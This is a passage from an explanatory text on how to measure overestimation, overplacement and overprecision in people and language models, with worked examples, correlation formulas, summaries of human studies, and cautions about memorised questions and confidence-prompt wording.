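| **Overplacement** | (14 − 13) − (12 − 15) = +4 | (11 − 13) − (12 − 10) = −4 |
| **Coverage** | 87.5% | 60% |

A calibrated model would get 35 or fewer hits about 37% of the time, so there is no evidence that A is overprecise. It would get 24 or fewer in under one test in a million, so B is clearly overprecise. If the gap between expected and actual score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points from set to set, the standard error of overestimation is 2.5/√40, or 0.4 points. A's +2 and B's −1 are then unlikely to be due to chance.

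Someone who wanted a single label would probably compare item confidence with accuracy. If the models' item confidence agreed with their expected scores, A would state 70% and B 55%, and both would get 60% right, so A would look overconfident and B underconfident. But B's intervals miss the true value 40% of the time, so anyone who trusted them because of this label would often be misled. Judged by coverage alone, A would look calibrated and B overconfident.

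Neither label would help a user choose between a model and its rival. A estimates that it leads by one point when it trails by three, and B estimates that it trails by two when it leads by two. Both would recommend the worse system, although their overplacement has opposite signs.

The averages can also hide the effect of difficulty. A's +2 could come from +5 on hard sets, +2 on medium ones and −1 on easy ones. Splitting coverage by difficulty is less useful, because with 13 sets in each group the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

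### The score that the measures share

Overestimation and overplacement both include the model's expected score minus its actual score, so they are not independent measurements. Write D for the amount by which the model overestimates itself and G for the amount by which it overestimates its rival. Then overplacement is D − G. If σD and σG are the standard deviations of D and G across sets, and r is the correlation between them,

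Correlation of D with D − G = (σD − r × σG) / √(σD² + σG² − 2r × σD × σG)

When the two standard deviations are equal, this simplifies to √((1 − r)/2), which is .71 if D and G are unrelated and .50 if they correlate at .5.

This correlation can appear even if a model's predictions never change. Suppose a model predicts a score of 14 for itself and 13 for its rival on every set. If the two actual scores are independent and have equal variance, the model's overestimation and overplacement will correlate at .71, only because both measures are calculated from its own actual score.

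The correlation turns negative when r × σG is larger than σD. This can happen when sets differ in difficulty and the model misjudges its rival by more than it misjudges itself. With σD = 1, σG = 2 and r = .8, the correlation is −.45.

The simulation by Krueger and Heck produced both signs, and their settings explain why. Self-estimates and estimates of others, which correlated at .55 and .2 with true scores, correlated at .4 with each other. They measured overplacement as the self-estimate minus the estimate of others, without subtracting the actual lead. The expected correlation with overestimation is therefore

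(1 − .4 − .55 + .2) / √(0.9 × 1.2) = .24

and their 5,000 cases gave .25. When they averaged the cases at each true score, most of the random variation disappeared. Each extra point of true score then lowered overestimation by 0.45 points and raised overplacement by 0.35, so the two moved in opposite directions almost perfectly.

Reporting D and G separately shows where the overplacement comes from. Half of A's +4 comes from overestimating itself by 2 and half from underestimating its rival by 2. B underestimates itself by only 1 but overestimates its rival by 3, so most of its error concerns the rival. To compare the errors across many models, an evaluator can calculate overestimation from half of the sets and overplacement from the other half. Luck on a particular set then can't affect both measures, though a model's real tendency to overrate itself still will.

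Overestimation can also affect coverage, because a misplaced interval misses more often. Suppose A has a 60% chance of getting each question right and all its intervals run from 10 to 18. They contain A's score 87% of the time, and nearly all the misses are scores below 10. Correcting A's overestimation by moving the intervals down two points would raise coverage to 96%. The intervals would then be slightly too wide, which means their extra width had been making up for their being placed too high.

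### Whether the errors go together in people

If overconfidence were a single trait, people who overestimated themselves on one test would tend to do so on others, and would also tend to overplace themselves and be overprecise. Li, Hale and Moore gave 381 baseball fans three ten-question tests, in which they predicted the winners of baseball games, solved visual puzzles and guessed people's weights from photographs. Ten months later, 138 of them took the tests again, plus a fourth on blurred images. In another study, 135 people predicted football results twice, a week apart.

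| Average correlation | Across three tasks | Across four tasks, ten months later | Football, a week apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimation | .12 | .15 | .29 |
| Overplacement | .10 | .19 | .21 |
| Overprecision | .68 | .65 | .49 |

Overestimation or overplacement on one task was thus a poor predictor of the same error on another. Overprecision looks far more stable, perhaps because of how the researchers measured it. Participants estimated how all participants' scores were distributed, and the researchers subtracted the variance of this estimate from the actual variance. The actual variance is the same for everyone who took the test, so the correlation shows only that some people consistently spread their percentages more widely than others. Overestimation, by contrast, includes each person's own score, which was mostly luck in the baseball test.

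Different measures of certainty were also only weakly correlated. Li, Hale and Moore had 242 people identify ten blurred images, estimate their score and express their certainty about that estimate in four ways: on a seven-point scale, with a bet of up to $1, with a 90% interval and with a belief distribution. The average correlation between these measures was .11. In a simulation of people who had coherent beliefs but gave similarly noisy answers, it was .46. Among 163 basketball fans who predicted the winning margin of a game, the average was .20, and interval width was almost uncorrelated with bet size. The simulated people bet only to maximise their expected winnings, so caution about gambling may explain some of the weak correlations. It can't explain why intervals and belief distributions, which involve no money, were so weakly correlated.

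Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached a different conclusion. They studied the same people across several domains and periods, and found that all three errors share a stable "common core". They accept that correlations between individual measures tend to be modest, but a weak correlation between single tests can still reflect a stable trait. If tests correlate at r on average, the total of k tests correlates with the total of k similar tests at

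k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two single tests correlate at .12, two batteries of 20 such tests correlate at .73. So a person's average overestimation over many quizzes is quite reliable, even though their overestimation on one quiz may be nearly useless for predicting their overestimation on the next.

*Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports a joint study by two research teams that disagreed about the answer. The teams used tasks on which performance was meant to be random, so that differences in ability could not distort the results. Among 942 American adults, those who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on others, which supports the view that some people are generally more confident than the facts justify. But when everyone has the same expected score, people differ in overconfidence only because they differ in confidence. The result doesn't show that the three errors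 would go together on a test where ability matters.

### People judging AI videos

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured all three errors on one task. Its 973 participants, all American adults, each watched 18 short, silent videos and judged which were AI-generated. Half of them were. Before starting, participants predicted how many they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. They also stated their confidence in each judgment.

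| | Self-assessment | Actual result | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share correct, predicted beforehand | 61.9% | 62.5% | −0.6 |
| Percentile rank, predicted beforehand | 62.8 | 50.0 | +12.8 |
| Confidence in single judgments | 63.7% | 62.5% | +1.2 |

Only overplacement differed significantly from zero, and it is hard to interpret because participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while the researchers ranked them against other participants. If people who take online studies are better than average at spotting AI videos, some of the apparent overplacement was justified.

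Xue and colleagues labelled the last row of differences overprecision, but they acknowledge that this measure can't cleanly separate excessive certainty from overestimation. Average confidence in single judgments is effectively another estimate of the overall score. The study therefore measured overestimation twice, once before the task and once during it, and did not measure overprecision separately.

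The three measures correlated strongly, at .78 for overestimation with overplacement and .65 for each of the other pairs. But a low score on the videos raises all three, so they would have correlated at roughly .35 to .5, given the study's standard deviations, even if people's three self-assessments had been unrelated to one another and to their accuracy. The remaining correlation suggests that people who rated themselves highly on one question also did so on the others.

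The shared score may also explain why Xue and colleagues' results on age differ from earlier research. In their study, older people had higher values on all three measures. They scored lower than younger people but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. According to Xue and colleagues, *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found that only overprecision rose with age.

Xue and colleagues also asked how likely participants were to share each video with family or friends. When the analysis included all three measures, only the one labelled overprecision was consistently associated with a greater willingness to share. Participants rated their confidence and their willingness to share at the same time, but made the other two self-assessments before seeing the videos, which may have strengthened the link. The finding is about confidence in single judgments, so it may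 not hold for people whose intervals are too narrow.

Earlier studies of people, as Xue and colleagues summarise them, show no consistent pattern. Overestimation and overplacement correlated at .53 in a study of cancer misinformation and at .82 in one of financial literacy, while overplacement and overprecision correlated at .60 in a study of interval estimates. These studies may have used the same score to calculate more than one measure, and if so, we can't tell from them how many separate errors there are.

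### What is known about models

Nobody seems to have published comparable results for language models, with all three errors measured separately on one test. Michael and colleagues called for such work in 2026. That April, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) announced a study that will compare people and models, but the study's main measure covers only overprecision.

The evidence suggests that a model's errors depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6's intervals, for example, came much closer to their nominal level on economic experiments than on news questions. Overestimation can also persist when a developer updates a model. Bittel reports that Cash and colleagues collected data from successive versions of the chatbots over two years and found overconfidence throughout. The versions therefore erred in the same direction, but the same models may not always be the most overconfident.

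Different signals of a model's confidence give different results, as measures of certainty do in people. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* finds that agreement among repeated answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Testing whether the three errors form one trait in models would take many models as well as many questions. With 12 models, an observed correlation of .5 between two errors has a 95% confidence interval from about −.10 to .83. The real uncertainty is larger if several models come from one developer, because they are likely to make similar errors and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

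### Memorised questions and different wordings

A model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training. Michael and colleagues consider this even more likely for published question sets such as SciQ than for the life tables behind LifeEval. Memorised answers raise the actual score, and the model may not allow for them when it predicts its score.

Suppose model A had memorised half of the 20 questions. It would get those ten right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 16 instead of 12. If its predictions stayed the same, its overestimation of 2 points would become an underestimation of 2, and its overplacement would fall from 4 points to zero. If only the rival had memorised questions, A's overplacement would grow instead. New questions avoid both problems, and an evaluator who also includes some old ones can see how much the results change.

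The wording of the confidence question can affect the results as much as the choice of test questions. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer and 80% when it gave a number. The evaluator should therefore use several wordings on every set and report the result for each. If overestimation is +2 with one wording and −1 with another, its sign depends on the wording. Extra wordings don't make the sample larger, so the standard error still depends on the 40 sets.

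Before calculating any errors, it is also worth checking that a model's confidence varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) reported nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If a model gives the same distribution for every set of questions, its overestimation will depend almost entirely on how hard the evaluator made them.

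The exact prompts and calculations also need to be public, because papers use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Kim and Kang reviewed earlier work and found one paper that calculated confidence from the probabilities of all the tokens in a model's reasoning, while another used agreement between sampled answers and the original answer.

### Precision about scores and about facts

The test described so far measures how precisely a model thinks it knows its own score. But a user who asks for the cost of a bridge cares whether the model's interval for the cost is wide enough. A model could be calibrated about its scores and still give intervals for facts that are far too narrow.

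An evaluator can measure both with numerical questions. An answer counts as right if it is close enough to the truth. In Li, Hale and Moore's weight-guessing task, for example, guesses had to be within 10 pounds, and participants expected to get 5.4 out of 10 right but got 1.9. In a separate copy of the conversation, the model gives a 90% interval for each quantity. The 40 sets then provide 800 intervals for facts and 40 for scores.

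Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for sets of 20 quantities, and typically 12 of the 20 intervals contain the truth. If the evaluator asks the model to predict that number and it answers 12, with a suitable range, it is overprecise about the facts but judges its own performance correctly. Its answers are incoherent, because anyone who believed those intervals would expect 18 to contain the truth. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants were similarly incoherent when they reported 50% confidence or less in their own 90% intervals.

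Moore's planned comparison of people and models measures precision about a whole distribution. It uses the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from the centre. For the student who gave 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to scores from 3 to 7, this is

0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 points

If these were her beliefs about a random classmate, and the real scores in the class had a mean absolute deviation of 1.5 points, she would be overprecise. But a matching deviation of 1.5 in her beliefs would not prove that she was calibrated. Soll and colleagues argue that a judge who is unsure where a distribution lies should spread her probabilities more widely than the distribution itself.
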